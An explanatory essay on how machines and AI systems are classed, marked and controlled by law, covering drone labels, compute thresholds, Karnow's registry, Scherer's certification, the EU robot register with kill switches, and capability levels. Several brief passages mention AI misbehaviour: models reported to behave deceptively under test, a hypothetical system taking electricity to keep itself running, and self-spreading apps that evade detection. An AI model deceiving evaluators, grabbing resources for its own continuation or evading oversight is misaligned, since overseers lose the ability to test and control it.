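# Class labels and built-in controls for advanced machines

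## What a class scheme for machines consists of

A class scheme is a rule that sorts machines into ordered classes and attaches duties to each class, with heavier duties for the higher ones. Most schemes also require a mark on the machine, which may be a printed label, a lamp, a serial code or a signed digital certificate. Some also require a built-in control, which is hardware or software inside the machine that limits, identifies or stops it. Governments have long classed lasers by beam power, and more recently they have classed small drones, largely by weight. Lawmakers, researchers and companies are now trying to class robots and AI systems in a similar way, but it is much less clear what to measure.

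A camera drone of about 800 grams from a European shop carries the letters CE and a class label, C1. It has the CE mark because drones fall under the European Union's CE rules, according to the accountancy body ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022). The buyer learns from the class label where the drone may fly and what training the pilot needs. A bystander cannot read the label when the drone is fifty metres up, and relies on a radio signal that gives the drone's serial number and its operator's registration. The label is most useful to an inspector, because the class sets the limits on weight, speed and noise that the drone must meet, and so determines what to test.

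Before that label could exist, somebody had to settle six things:

- the property that decides the class (the classifying property)
- the values at which one class ends and the next begins (the thresholds)
- who assigns the class
- what form the mark takes
- which duties come with each class, including any built-in controls
- how an authority finds and corrects machines that break the rules

### What decides the class

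Some schemes classify machines by a physical quantity or an input, such as weight, beam power or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat more than 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission estimates that this is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data. Training compute is a practical criterion because developers know how much they used, a point made in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions from the policy group Aspen Digital.

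A scheme can instead classify a machine by what it does in a test, which for AI systems is called a capability evaluation. This is closer to what people worry about, but the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. In the handbook's entry on the Commission guidelines, Stan Adams warns that firms may test their models too little, whether to avoid regulation or for other reasons, and that researchers have already reported models that behave deceptively under test. The test also needs a clear pass mark. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many tasks "competently", but the Commission did not explain that word in its guidelines.

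Finally, the class can depend on how the machine is used. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a system is high-risk if it makes or substantially shapes decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. This is sensible, because the same program can matter little in one office and do serious harm in another. But a class based on use is hard to show with a mark, because the maker applies the mark at the factory, before the machine is used. Cavello and colleagues relay an example from a 2025 law-journal article by Claire Boine and David Rolnick, in which a schoolteacher decides to grade pupils with a general-purpose language model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school has become the provider of a high-risk system under EU law and must complete the paperwork the law requires.

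### Proxies and their two errors

The thing a rule is really about is often hard to measure, so the drafters pick something easy that tends to go along with it. That substitute is a proxy. Suppose a city wants to license delivery robots that could break a pedestrian's leg. Its inspectors cannot drive robots into legs, so the city uses weight and requires a licence above 25 kilograms. Here are ten invented robots:

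| Robot | Weight (kg) | Top speed (m/s) | Energy at top speed (joules) | Can break a leg? | Needs a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 16 | no | no |
| B | 12 | 2 | 24 | no | no |
| C | 15 | 6 | 270 | yes | no |
| D | 18 | 2 | 36 | no | no |
| E | 22 | 5 | 275 | yes | no |
| F | 24 | 2 | 48 | no | no |
| G | 27 | 2 | 54 | no | yes |
| H | 31 | 4 | 248 | yes | yes |
| I | 40 | 1 | 20 | no | yes |
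| J | 55 | 3 | 248 | yes | yes |

The city's rule requires a licence for four robots, two of which, G and I, are harmless. It doesn't require one for C and E, which are light but fast and can break a leg. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023), a review of schemes for classifying AI systems, calls a classification "overinclusive" if it takes in harmless cases and "underinclusive" if it leaves out dangerous ones, and the city's rule is both.

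Moving the threshold does not help much. At 14 kilograms, the city would require licenses for all four dangerous robots, but also for four of the six harmless ones. At 50 kilograms, it would exempt all six harmless robots, but also three dangerous ones. Kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed, works better. A threshold of 100 joules correctly separates the dangerous robots from the harmless ones in this group of ten. But the inspector would need a test track instead of scales, and the maker could change the top speed with a software update the week after the test. An energy threshold would also miss a slow robot with a crushing gripper.

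A regulator that errs on the side of covering too many systems will catch more of the dangerous ones, but Mökander and colleagues object that the extra administration costs money. They cite an estimate from the Center for Data Innovation that the AI Act as first drafted would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, though they admit that it is hard to know how precise this figure is.

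Training compute is also a proxy. Critics whose work Cavello and colleagues summarise argue that it fails in both of the ways the robots illustrate, because better data or a better design can make a model more capable without extra compute, and because harms such as bias and misinformation occur in general-purpose models of every size.

Makers know where the threshold is and can design around it. The maker of robot H could swap its steel frame for aluminium, bring it down to 24.5 kilograms and sell it without a licence. At the same top speed, the robot would still carry 196 joules and still break legs. When many makers do this, products cluster just below the threshold and thin out just above it, which is called bunching. Bunching defeats a rule only to the extent that makers can change the proxy without reducing the danger. If the city had set the threshold at 100 joules instead, the same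 maker would have had to slow the 31-kilogram robot to about 2.5 metres per second, which is what the city wanted.

For AI models, this is so far a prediction. Boine and Rolnick argue that the EU's compute threshold for models with "systemic risk", 10²⁵ operations, may lead developers to tune their models to stay under it without making them any safer. That is plausible, but the handbook's entry on the Act, which repeats the argument, gives no count of models that developers have kept under the threshold this way.

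### Who assigns the class and what the mark means

Usually the maker assigns the class, with or without a later check by an authority. This is called self-classification, and the obvious worry is that the maker has an interest in a low class. Mökander and colleagues describe this problem in companies that rate the risk of their own AI systems. Executives under pressure to cut costs don't want too many risks flagged, and a project manager would rather deal with a risk quietly than report something that might end the project.

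European product law addresses this worry through conformity assessment, which shows before sale that a product meets the rules for its class. According to Latvia's consumer protection authority, PTAC, the manufacturer first checks the product against the essential requirements on health, safety and the environment. Where necessary, a notified body, which is an independent organisation, also assesses it. The manufacturer can affix the CE marking only after drawing up a declaration of conformity.

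The CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. Belgium's economy ministry, FPS Economy, explains that the marking does not mean the product comes from Europe. Manufacturers may put it only on goods for which EU law provides it. The marking has no grades, so on a drone, the class label next to it indicates the drone's rank.

According to the European Union's *CE marking* page, the declaration covers the product as it was when placed on the market, which the law defines as its first supply there, and may no longer hold if somebody modifies the product afterwards. A big enough change makes the product legally new. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's guidance has a three-point test for this. The first point is whether the product's original performance,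 purpose or type has changed. This question comes up far more often for a machine whose abilities depend on software that its maker updates every month than for a toaster.

All of these marks apply to machines. Labels that identify a text or image as AI-generated are a separate subject with separate laws.

### Duties and checks

Duties range from a printed warning to a ban. Unlike the other duties, built-in controls do not rely on the user's goodwill. For example, software that blocks take-off near an airport stops even pilots who don't know the rule against flying there or would ignore it, unless they find a way to remove the software.

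Once a product is on sale, market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. The legal definition of market surveillance, reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Market surveillance* page, covers everything these authorities do to make sure that products comply with EU requirements and to protect the public interest behind those requirements. Officials test products and can order a firm to correct or withdraw them. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets member states allow their authorities to reclaim the full cost, including testing and storage, from the firm when a product fails to comply.

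How well a class scheme works depends a good deal on the property it uses to classify machines. Anyone with scales can check a drone's weight. Checking training compute requires asking the developer for records, and checking an ability requires repeating the test or trusting whoever ran it.

### Switch, ladder and matrix

The six choices can produce quite different schemes. Mökander and colleagues reviewed the literature on classifying AI systems and found three models. A switch is a yes-or-no test, where the rules apply only to systems that meet the definition. A ladder ranks systems by risk. A matrix scores them on several dimensions; the OECD has published one that covers the context of use, the data, the model and the task.

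The clearest of these scales comes from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that proposed five levels of potential harm. Systems at the first level would face no special measures. The second level would add duties such as transparency, and the third would require approval before use. The fourth would add a live interface through which a supervisor can watch the system at all times, which is effectively a built-in control. Systems at the fifth would be completely or partially banned.

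The review judges each model by whether it fits its purpose, whether ordinary staff can apply it and whether it will last. The switch is easy to apply but coarse. The ladder fits its purpose and lasts well because it does not mention any particular technology, but somebody has to estimate the risk of each system first, and exact probabilities are seldom known. The matrix gives the fullest picture, but it takes the most work and dates quickly as the technology changes. The review reached these verdicts by reasoning and did not compare organisations that used the different models. They still seem about right, and they help to explain why regulators of physical products like ladders whose rungs are weights or power levels. Such a ladder is nearly as easy to use as a switch, although, like any proxy for risk, it will class some products too high and others too low.

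Regulators can also combine the models. The draft AI Act that the review examined first uses a switch to decide whether something is an AI system, then places whatever qualifies on a ladder.

### Which machines count as AI

That opening switch is hard to build. Cavello and colleagues trace nearly all legal definitions of AI to four families, which classify quite ordinary software differently.

The oldest definition of AI in US federal law, from a defence act of 2018, lists five descriptions of AI. One covers techniques that approximate "a cognitive task". Mark Dalton writes in his entry that this could arguably include basic statistical models. This breadth did little harm in a law meant to coordinate and fund military projects, but it causes trouble when someone borrows the wording for a regulation that needs a precise scope.

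A second family of definitions descends from the OECD's, whose current version depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, objects that this includes traditional weather forecasts, which hardly anyone would call AI, but excludes rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA, which do not infer anything. Colorado copied the wording almost exactly, yet Rumman Chowdhury, in the handbook's entry on Colorado, reads it as covering rule-based systems. Since two specialists in the same volume read "infers" in opposite ways, a manufacturer's lawyers will be able to as well.

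Other drafters define a class by a system's role in decisions, regardless of its technology. A US bill of 2022, reintroduced in 2025, covers any computational system whose result serves as a basis for a decision. Critics say that such a definition would cover a spreadsheet, and B Cavello replies that it would and should if somebody uses the spreadsheet to make consequential decisions. A 2025 rule from California's privacy regulator covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can stay outside the rule by having a person review each decision, if that person understands the output, weighs the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

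The newest family covers general-purpose models. California's SB-53, also from 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning.

The 2022 bill covers a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants, California's privacy rule covers it only if no competent person reviews its rankings, and SB-53 does not cover it at all. Nicholas Garcia, one of the handbook's editors, concludes that lawmakers should sometimes leave AI undefined and regulate the harm directly, since discrimination and unsafe products are much older than AI. He also observes that companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "developer" often determine whom a law covers. Rules for physical machines have mostly managed without any definition of AI, since they can use properties such as a drone's weight, which is the same whether its autopilot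 follows hand-written rules or learned to fly from data.

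## Two registers that were proposed and never built

Two proposals would have registered machines by how intelligent or autonomous they are, even though a machine's intelligence, unlike its weight, can change with its software. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow suggested a registry of software agents in 1996, and the European Parliament asked for a register of advanced robots in 2017, but nobody built either one. Karnow's main difficulty was that a program can change after someone has certified it. The Parliament had trouble saying which machines it meant.

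### Karnow's Turing Registry

Karnow, a former federal prosecutor who practised computer law in San Francisco, was trying to solve a problem with how injured people are compensated. An injured person who sues in an American court must normally show a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the injury for the law to hold someone responsible. That depends largely on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that type of harm. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996) argued that courts would be unable to decide what was foreseeable once many programs from different makers made decisions together.

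Karnow's main example is an imaginary air-traffic system, Alef, made up of many programs on many computers. Alef might learn that collision warnings sound long before a collision is close, and start to route aircraft nearer to obstacles than it should. Engineers could forbid this mistake once they had seen it, but they could not list all such mistakes beforehand. Enough fixed rules to make Alef safe would also prevent the flexible work that justified having it. Karnow concluded that courts should treat Alef's unforeseeable errors like unexpected fog, for which no human is to blame, which would leave the victims with nobody to sue.

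He proposed the Turing Registry, named after the one in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, to pay them anyway. Suppose a developer submits an agent that learns its owner's travel habits and books trips through the computers of airlines and hotels. The Registry's examiners ask how likely the agent is to interact with agents outside the travel business, whether it contains a virus, how it responds to remote instructions, how quickly it cancels itself if it ends up in another network, and which decisions it can make alone.

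The examiners then set a premium that rises with the agent's intelligence, by which Karnow means its reactivity, its creativity and its ability to handle many contexts. An agent that could reach the controls of a power grid or a nuclear plant would be very expensive to register. The scheme is therefore more a sliding scale of prices than a set of classes, though a registry could easily have grouped the prices into bands.

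Once the developer has paid, the Registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the agent. In Karnow's examples, United Airlines and Hilton Hotels admit only agents that carry one. The law doesn't have to require registration, because a travel agent that no airline or hotel will admit is useless.

Sooner or later an agent will do some damage, for example by booking five floors of a hotel at Christmas to be sure of getting a room. The Registry would check whether a certified agent was involved and, if so, pay the hotel. Nobody would have to prove which program went wrong or whether its author was careless. Most ordinary insurance policies, by contrast, exclude some causes of loss, such as the customer's own wilful acts, so insurers and customers go to court over what caused the loss.

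Karnow acknowledged gaps in the Registry's coverage. If Alef took electricity from a neighbourhood to keep itself running, the residents might get no compensation, because the Registry covers only damage at sites that admit certified agents. He expected this to matter less as more of the infrastructure joined the network. He also left open how much of the loss from an accident the Registry should cover. A mid-air collision, for example, can lower the share price of a company that makes radar parts. He suggested that the Registry could limit its contracts to immediate damage or cap the payment for each agent, site or event.

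Karnow's pricing looks less reliable than he allowed. He reasoned that agents behave randomly, but that an examiner could estimate the odds, as a life insurer estimates the odds of death. He left the method to engineers. But life insurers have long records of deaths to work from, and a new agent has no record of claims. A million customers may also run copies of the same agent, so one flaw could produce a million claims in a day.

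Intelligence is also a doubtful proxy for danger. A clever agent that can only book restaurant tables may do less harm than a crude script with access to a power station. Karnow's list of questions is better than his summary of it, because most of the questions concern what the agent can access and who can stop it.

### Certifying a program that keeps changing

Karnow raised the hardest objection himself. The agents he had in mind would copy themselves, send pieces of their code to work on other computers, and modify the rest. The code that scrambles an airline's database in June may have little in common with the code the examiners saw in January. Karnow compared the inspector's task to nailing Jell-O to a wall. An inspector who finds a fragment of the code cannot always tell whether it came from a certified agent, since digital copies are identical to their originals.

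Karnow proposed certifying messages instead of programs. The Registry would approve a program only if it attached an authenticating tag to every message it sent. Hosts would check each message and refuse any without a valid tag, so they would not need to know which program had sent it or how that program had changed. Karnow took the idea from biology. A virus can mutate enough to escape the immune system while one stretch of its genetic sequence stays the same, and a program could similarly keep its tag while everything else about it varied.

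A digital signature solves part of the problem by showing that the sender held a particular secret key and that nobody altered the message on the way. If tagged messages emptied the hotel's booking system, the Registry knows that it has to pay, which is most of what a compensation scheme needs.

But the tag is no evidence that the program is still the one the examiners rated. Suppose they estimate that the travel agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $200,000 of damage. A fair premium, before the Registry's own costs, is $200. Over the next few months the agent learns to move money between its owner's bank accounts to catch cheap fares, and the chance rises to one in a hundred. The fair premium is now $2,000, but the tags on its messages are still valid and the Registry still collects $200. If many agents improve in this way, the Registry runs out of money.

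The secret key is another problem, because a program that can copy itself and sign its own messages may also copy the key, and anyone who captures a copy can then sign whatever they like. The Registry could issue keys that expire after a month and re-examine each agent before renewing its key. That would help with both problems, but somebody would have to look at the changed program every month and decide what it had become, which is the job Karnow wanted to avoid. His tags can identify who should pay, but they cannot keep a machine's class up to date, which a class scheme needs.

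### Scherer's certificate that limits lawsuits

Karnow relied on airlines and hotels to turn uncertified agents away. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, instead proposed rewarding the makers of certified systems with protection in court after an accident. Under his model law, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could still sell uncertified ones.

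Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a visitor's hand and she claims $300,000. If the agency has certified the robot's AI system, she must prove that somebody was negligent in designing, making or operating it. If it has not, the companies are strictly liable, so she need not prove negligence. Their liability is also joint and several, so she can collect the full $300,000 from any one of them, including the dealer that sold the robot. That dealer then has to recover the other companies' shares from them. Dealers would therefore have good reason to examine an uncertified robot carefully before stocking it, even if its maker had too little money to worry about lawsuits.

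This reverses Karnow's arrangement, in which certification would guarantee that victims were paid without an argument about fault. Scherer would give the victims of certified systems a harder case to prove. If all the companies involved were insolvent, a public fund would pay the victims, but they would still have to prove negligence first. The bargain is fair to victims only if the agency's tests prevent accidents.

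An applicant for certification would hand over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software on which it had tested the system, and the test results. The agency would then run its own tests, and could certify a system for some settings only. Developers could experiment before certification without facing strict liability, provided they did so in a closed environment. Scherer suggests that the rules might bar such experiments on networked computers, robots that can handle objects, or systems above some level of computing power.

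His treatment of changing software is more practical than Karnow's. The agency would have a quick procedure for new versions, modelled on the American approval process for generic drugs. A maker would lose its protection if it sold a system to a dealer without forbidding modifications in a licence. If the parties to a lawsuit disagreed about whether a system was still the certified version, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to find the point at which it had ceased to be. That point would separate the companies with limited liability from those that are strictly liable.

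This works well if a dealer has replaced a module on a known date. It works less well when a robot has learned from two years in a warehouse, since no company made a change and the robot may not have changed at any single point. A judge would have to decide whether the agency had certified only the robot as it was on the first day or also everything it might learn. The agency could settle this in advance by certifying only a limited range of learning, but then its examiners would need to know what the robot could become within that range.

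Scherer offered the plan to start a discussion. He conceded that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, a stricter system might be necessary, in which every product needs an agency's approval before sale. Liability is a poor deterrent against harm too large for any company to pay for.

### The European Parliament's smart robots

A year later, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a directive on robots. It made the request in a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), based on its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), for which Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, was responsible. Members adopted the resolution on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* summary page.

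The Parliament wanted a common European definition of "smart autonomous robots". The annex to the resolution gives four characteristics that the Commission should take into consideration:

- whether the robot can become autonomous by using sensors or swapping data with its surroundings, and by analysing what it receives
- whether it can learn from what happens to it and from its dealings with others
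- what kind of physical support it has
- whether it can adjust what it does to suit its surroundings

The main text has a slightly different list, in which learning is optional and the robot must have "at least a minor physical support" and not be biologically alive. So the Parliament had not settled whether a smart robot has to learn, but it defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence.

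Three familiar machines show how the annex's list would work as a test:

| Machine | Autonomy from sensors or data | Learns | Physical support | Adapts | Smart robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner that maps a flat | yes | yes, it remembers the rooms | yes | yes | yes |
| Factory arm that repeats a fixed program | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Chatbot | partly, it exchanges data with users | in some versions | only the computer it runs on | yes | unclear |

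The vacuum cleaner, which might trip its owner, meets all four conditions, while the factory arm, which can kill a worker who steps into its path, meets only one. Whether the chatbot fits the definition depends largely on whether a computer in a data centre counts as physical support. If it does, the condition excludes nothing, because every other program also runs on a computer. If it doesn't, a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice is outside the definition unless it is built into something like a toy.

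The four characteristics describe how a machine works and have little to do with how much harm it can do. Using them as a proxy for danger would lead to the same two errors as a weight limit for delivery robots, and they are harder to measure than weight.

The Parliament wanted registration only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots", and it asked the Commission to write the criteria, so officials could have exempted vacuum cleaners. But they would have needed some other property, such as speed, strength or access to the public, to decide which robots to register, and the resolution does not name one.

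### A number, a fund and a kill switch

The register was meant to make robots traceable across the whole EU, perhaps under a new European agency for robotics and AI. The Parliament also asked the Commission to study several ways of paying for damage. One would have given each robot an individual number in the register, which anyone dealing with the robot could use to look up the compensation fund behind it. The entry would have shown the kind of fund, the limit of its liability for damage to property, and who had contributed.

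The proposal left open whether there would be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors would pay once, when they put the robot on the market, or regularly during its lifetime. Makers, programmers, owners and users who contributed might get limited liability in return. This is close to Scherer's bargain, except that they would get the protection by paying into a fund instead of passing a safety test.

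A registered robot is easier to identify than a registered program. A delivery robot that knocks someone over has the same body and number it left the factory with, however many updates it has had since. This mostly solves Karnow's first problem, finding the right account to charge. But the number would not show that last week's update had doubled the robot's speed. A bystander could also use the number only if they could find it, and the Parliament did not specify whether it should appear on the robot, or where.

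The provision for switching robots off is a single line in the annex's model licence for designers, which tells them to integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. A red button on the lid of a robot vacuum cleaner would meet this provision. The line doesn't specify who may use the switch, whether it must work from a distance, or whether a more capable robot needs a better one. A surgical robot should not shut down abruptly in the middle of an operation, and the phrase about design objectives presumably allows for such cases, but it leaves the decision to the designer.

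The Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the robot's decisions. Such a recorder would be useful after an accident, though if a trained neural network controls the robot, it may be easier to record what the robot sensed and did than why. The members did not want to build moral rules into robots. They held that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, must apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert those laws into machine code.

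### Why the Commission chose another route

The Commission was lukewarm from the start. In the debate on the day before the vote, research commissioner Carlos Moedas told members that EU law already applied to robots, including the rules on machinery, product safety and data protection. He added that the Commission was reviewing the product liability directive and consulting on who should pay for damage by autonomous systems, as The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports. In May 2017 the Commission published a paper with plans for product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review's summary.

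*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes how the Commission then set up expert groups and eventually answered the Parliament piecemeal, through the EU AI Act and a new Machinery Regulation. "Smart robot" never became a legal term. The Machinery Regulation, which will apply in full in 2027, does not use the word "robot". It covers machinery, defined roughly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. This definition includes factory arms. Independent bodies must assess certain riskier machines, including some in which learning software performs a safety function, and some household appliances are exempt.

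This is a better classification of physical danger than the Parliament's because it starts from moving parts and safety functions. It doesn't help someone who has been hit by a robot find out whose it is. Mahler calls it a limited and conservative response to the Parliament's request. He also notes that robots had not spread through public places as quickly as people expected in 2017, so the lack of a register probably did little harm in those years. China has since introduced identity codes for humanoid robots.

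Robot makers had openly opposed the register. In *European Parliament’s motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*, Heney (2017) reports the position of their association, EUnited Robotics. It complained that the definition lumped together self-driving cars, medical devices, toys, industrial robots and software, which is hard to deny. It also claimed that registration, compulsory insurance and a fund would impose "huge costs" on small firms and bring no benefits. The association gave no figures, and its members would have had to pay these costs.

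EUnited also disputed the reason for having a fund at all. It expected no robot in the next ten to fifteen years to be so autonomous that the people and companies behind it could not be held accountable. If that is right, Karnow and the Parliament were both solving a problem that did not exist yet. But a company can be accountable in principle while its victim has no way to prove the case. The Parliament pointed out that under the product liability directive of 1985 an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. With a robot that learns, proving the defect and the link could require an expensive expert and access to the maker's records. That is a decent argument for a black box, and for a fund if the black box is not enough. It is a weaker argument for registering every smart robot, since the owner is present at most accidents and can be identified without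 a register.

Members of the Parliament also disagreed. Kaja Kallas, who wrote the industry committee's opinion, warned against shifting all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers when something goes wrong. Michał Boni, who wrote the civil liberties committee's opinion, wanted it to be possible to register and monitor all artificial intelligence, but said in the same speech that it was the wrong time for strong regulation.

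Much of the publicity went to another option on the Parliament's list, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, regretted this in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017). He called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", but he strongly supported a European agency and safety certification for robots, arguing that people trust airliners partly because of tough certification and thorough accident investigation. The comparison is a good one for certification, but an airliner is much easier to define than a smart robot.

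### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

Better drafters might not have helped the Parliament. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that there may be no right definition of a robot, because the technologies are too varied and change too fast. A broad definition covers things nobody had in mind, a narrow one misses things it should cover, and either can soon become irrelevant. They suggest that California's legislature defined "bot" so broadly that the term might include people who own smartphones.

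An Insurance Journal article about their work gives further examples. A US cybersecurity statute from the 1980s covers "federal interest computers", a term that now technically includes many refrigerators. Some states require every car to have a driver. That rule was harmless while only people could drive, but it later meant companies had to put a person in the driver's seat of each self-driving car they tested.

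Casey and Lemley's first remedy is to regulate behaviour instead of things, or "regulate verbs, not nouns". Congress did this in 2016 with a law against ticket scalping, which restricts getting around the security measures on ticket websites and so does not need to define a scalper's bot. Where a law must tell robots from other things, they would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a law still needs a definition, they would have regulators write it instead of legislators, and keep it short-lived.

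The first remedy, regulating conduct, works when the conduct is wrong whoever does it. It is harder to apply to a register, which lists things, because a maker has to know before the first sale whether its product belongs on the list. Case-by-case decisions have the same drawback, since a court rules only after the robot has been sold. Of the remedies, only a short-lived definition written by a regulator suits a class scheme. Scherer had reached nearly the same conclusion four years earlier. He left the definition of AI to his proposed agency, which would have to review it periodically and get the legislature to ratify it.

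Lawmakers have been slow to take the advice. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law review article, still finds that few of the bodies trying to regulate AI can define it. Recent American bills often define robots by their physical form. Alden and Michael (2026), in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, warn that a vague definition can accidentally cover robot vacuum cleaners, or exempt a machine with the same security weaknesses as a humanoid because it rolls on wheels. Their post, on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of the GUARD Act of 2026, which would have intelligence agencies assess whether certain robots belong on a federal list of security risks. The bill covers robots that move on two or four jointed limbs, so the maker of a four-legged robot could avoid the definition by adding two more legs.

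Alden and Michael would regulate robots according to their autonomy instead of their bodies. The foundation's own scheme, *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), has one scale for the body and another for the level of autonomy, and leaves out cars, drones and watercraft. Grading autonomy is much harder than counting legs. ISO 8373, the international standard for robot vocabulary, requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy", but Alden and Michael found little guidance in it on how to assess that degree.

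## Proposals to rank AI systems by what they can do

Several authors have tried to grade software by its autonomy or intelligence, and three of them attached legal consequences to the grades. The lawyer Eran Kahana would require permits for the most capable systems. Interface, a European think tank, would use an AI agent's autonomy to help decide who pays for the damage it does. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would require official approval for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would ban any that exceed a limit on computing power. These authors define nearly all their classes in words, so a system's class can depend on how someone interprets a phrase.

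### Kahana's levels A to D

Kahana presented his levels at a conference on intellectual property in 2012, soon after Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. He wanted to know who is responsible when a program infringes somebody's rights without a human telling it to. His summary of the talk, *Artificial Intelligence App Taxonomy and Iterative Liability* (Stanford Law School), describes four kinds of app. Level A apps only answer queries. Level B apps also fetch data from outside the device, for example from websites. Level C apps select their own sources and how to present the results. Level D apps can reprogram any part of their own behaviour in unpredictable ways and create other apps without human involvement.

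Kahana opposed making developers strictly liable for what level D apps do, since the developers probably could not have foreseen it. Under his proposal, which he called "iterative liability", a court would start with the developer but excuse the developer if the app had acted independently enough. The injured party would then have nobody to sue, a gap that Karnow's registry was supposed to fill. Kahana also considered deleting any app that infringes, but doubted that this would work for long against apps that spread by themselves and evade detection.

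In 2022 he turned the levels into a permit scheme, Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*:

| Level | What the system does | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| A | responds to queries, prompts and commands, using internal datasets | none |
| B | also uses external datasets, such as the internet or connected devices | optional |
| C | also works with "minimal human intervention (human-in-the-loop)" | optional/mandatory |
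| D | has robust long-term autonomy, self-replicates, recursively self-improves, imitates human action and exceeds human intelligence | mandatory |

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. The scheme also sets a level of compliance with core principles over the system's life, rising from "low/elevated" at level A to "high" at level D.

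The lower levels are a poor guide to danger. A chatbot that can use what it learned in training to explain how to culture a deadly virus would be at level A, while an app that looks up tomorrow's weather would be at the higher level B. A developer also cannot tell from "optional/mandatory" at level C which of the two applies.

Kahana planned to add a second scale for how a system is used, so that the system's full class would be a code such as "A2". Stanford Law School's *The AI Utility Levels Schema* lists uses ranging from targeted advertising, through playing chess and buying goods, to negotiating contracts and suing people. The second scale would help with the weather app, which would score low on it.

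### What "exceeds human intelligence" could mean

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, made the comparison with humans more exact. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The framework uses a two-way grid that later authors have often borrowed or disputed. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, or the range of tasks it can do that well. The framework grades autonomy separately.

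Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds for each class. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo was a narrow virtuoso system. DeepMind put the general systems of about 2024 in the lowest class of AI, "emerging".

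Percentiles improve on "exceeds human intelligence", but the result still depends on which tasks the tester picks. Suppose a system beats 99% of skilled adults at translation, 97% at tax law, 92% at programming, 80% at chemistry and 40% at planning a wedding. It reaches the 90th percentile on three of the five tasks, so it ranks as an expert. If the tester replaces programming with copy-editing, at which the system beats 60% of skilled adults, it ranks only as competent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. The paper adds that DeepMind, which wrote the levels, has no fixed procedure for revising them, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to the company. That would be a serious flaw in a law, since DeepMind also makes AI systems.

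Others have revised or replaced the grid. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores each system from 0 to 100% by comparing it with a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats DeepMind's levels as a first step and adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match, because existing tests miss some of those abilities and lack robust comparisons with people. A legislature that adopted Kahana's phrase would have to choose among these measures, and the same system could pass one and fail another.

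### Interface's five levels of autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) avoids most comparisons with humans. The brief covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions for a user without constant supervision. It grades them from level 1, the simplest, to level 5, fully autonomous, by asking three things:

- whether the agent does narrow, predefined tasks or pursues broad goals
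- whether the user or the agent decides when to act and how
- whether it works in a closed system, on a few approved sites or on the open web

The answers can suggest different ranks for the same system. A share-trading bot has one narrow task and may deal with a single exchange, but it decides for itself when to buy and sell. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight to give each answer.

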